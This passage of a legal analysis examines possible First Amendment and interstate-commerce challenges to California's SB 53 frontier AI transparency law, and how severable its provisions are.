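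A victory for California in that case would help SB 53 but would not settle its validity, because a list of data sources is mostly factual, while a risk assessment contains judgement. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court treated the requirement as compelling opinion, even though the reports went to the state and not to the public. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53's risk summaries, including the confidential ones.

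California has several good replies to a constitutional challenge. Unlike the children's law, which required companies to judge lawful expression, SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state also does not dictate a developer's conclusions, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and summarises only tests it has conducted. Developers may redact trade secrets, so an argument like xAI's that disclosure confiscates property would be weaker here.

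Some of the Act's provisions would be easier to defend than others. A model's release date and supported languages are plainly factual, and incident reports are mostly factual. The risk summaries are more open to challenge. The ban on misleading statements is easy to defend when applied to advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It would be harder to defend if Attorney General Bonta used it against an executive's newspaper article opposing AI regulation, because political speech gets much stronger protection.

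### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. SB 53 does not favour Californian companies, so a challenger would have to argue that it unduly burdens interstate commerce or object to its reach beyond California.

The main precedent favours California. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a state ban on selling meat from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the affected farms were outside the state, but the Court declined to strike down a law merely because it changed how companies operated in other states. Publishing safety documents, as the Act requires, is surely less burdensome than rebuilding barns to comply with the pork law.

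The pork law applied to sales in California, but SB 53's definitions do not mention the state. If a Texas company trained a frontier model in Texas and sold it only to customers outside California, it would have a strong objection to being penalised for a missing transparency report, because California would be regulating business conducted wholly elsewhere. A court could avoid the problem by applying the usual presumption that California's statutes govern only conduct connected with the state. The objection would help few companies, because most leading developers work or sell in California.

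SB 53's provisions are severable, so if a court found one unconstitutional, the rest would stay in force as long as they could work without it. A ruling against the requirement to publish risk summaries could leave incident reporting and employee protections intact. The duty to follow a framework might also survive even if the developer no longer had to publish it, but outsiders could then hardly tell whether the developer was following it.
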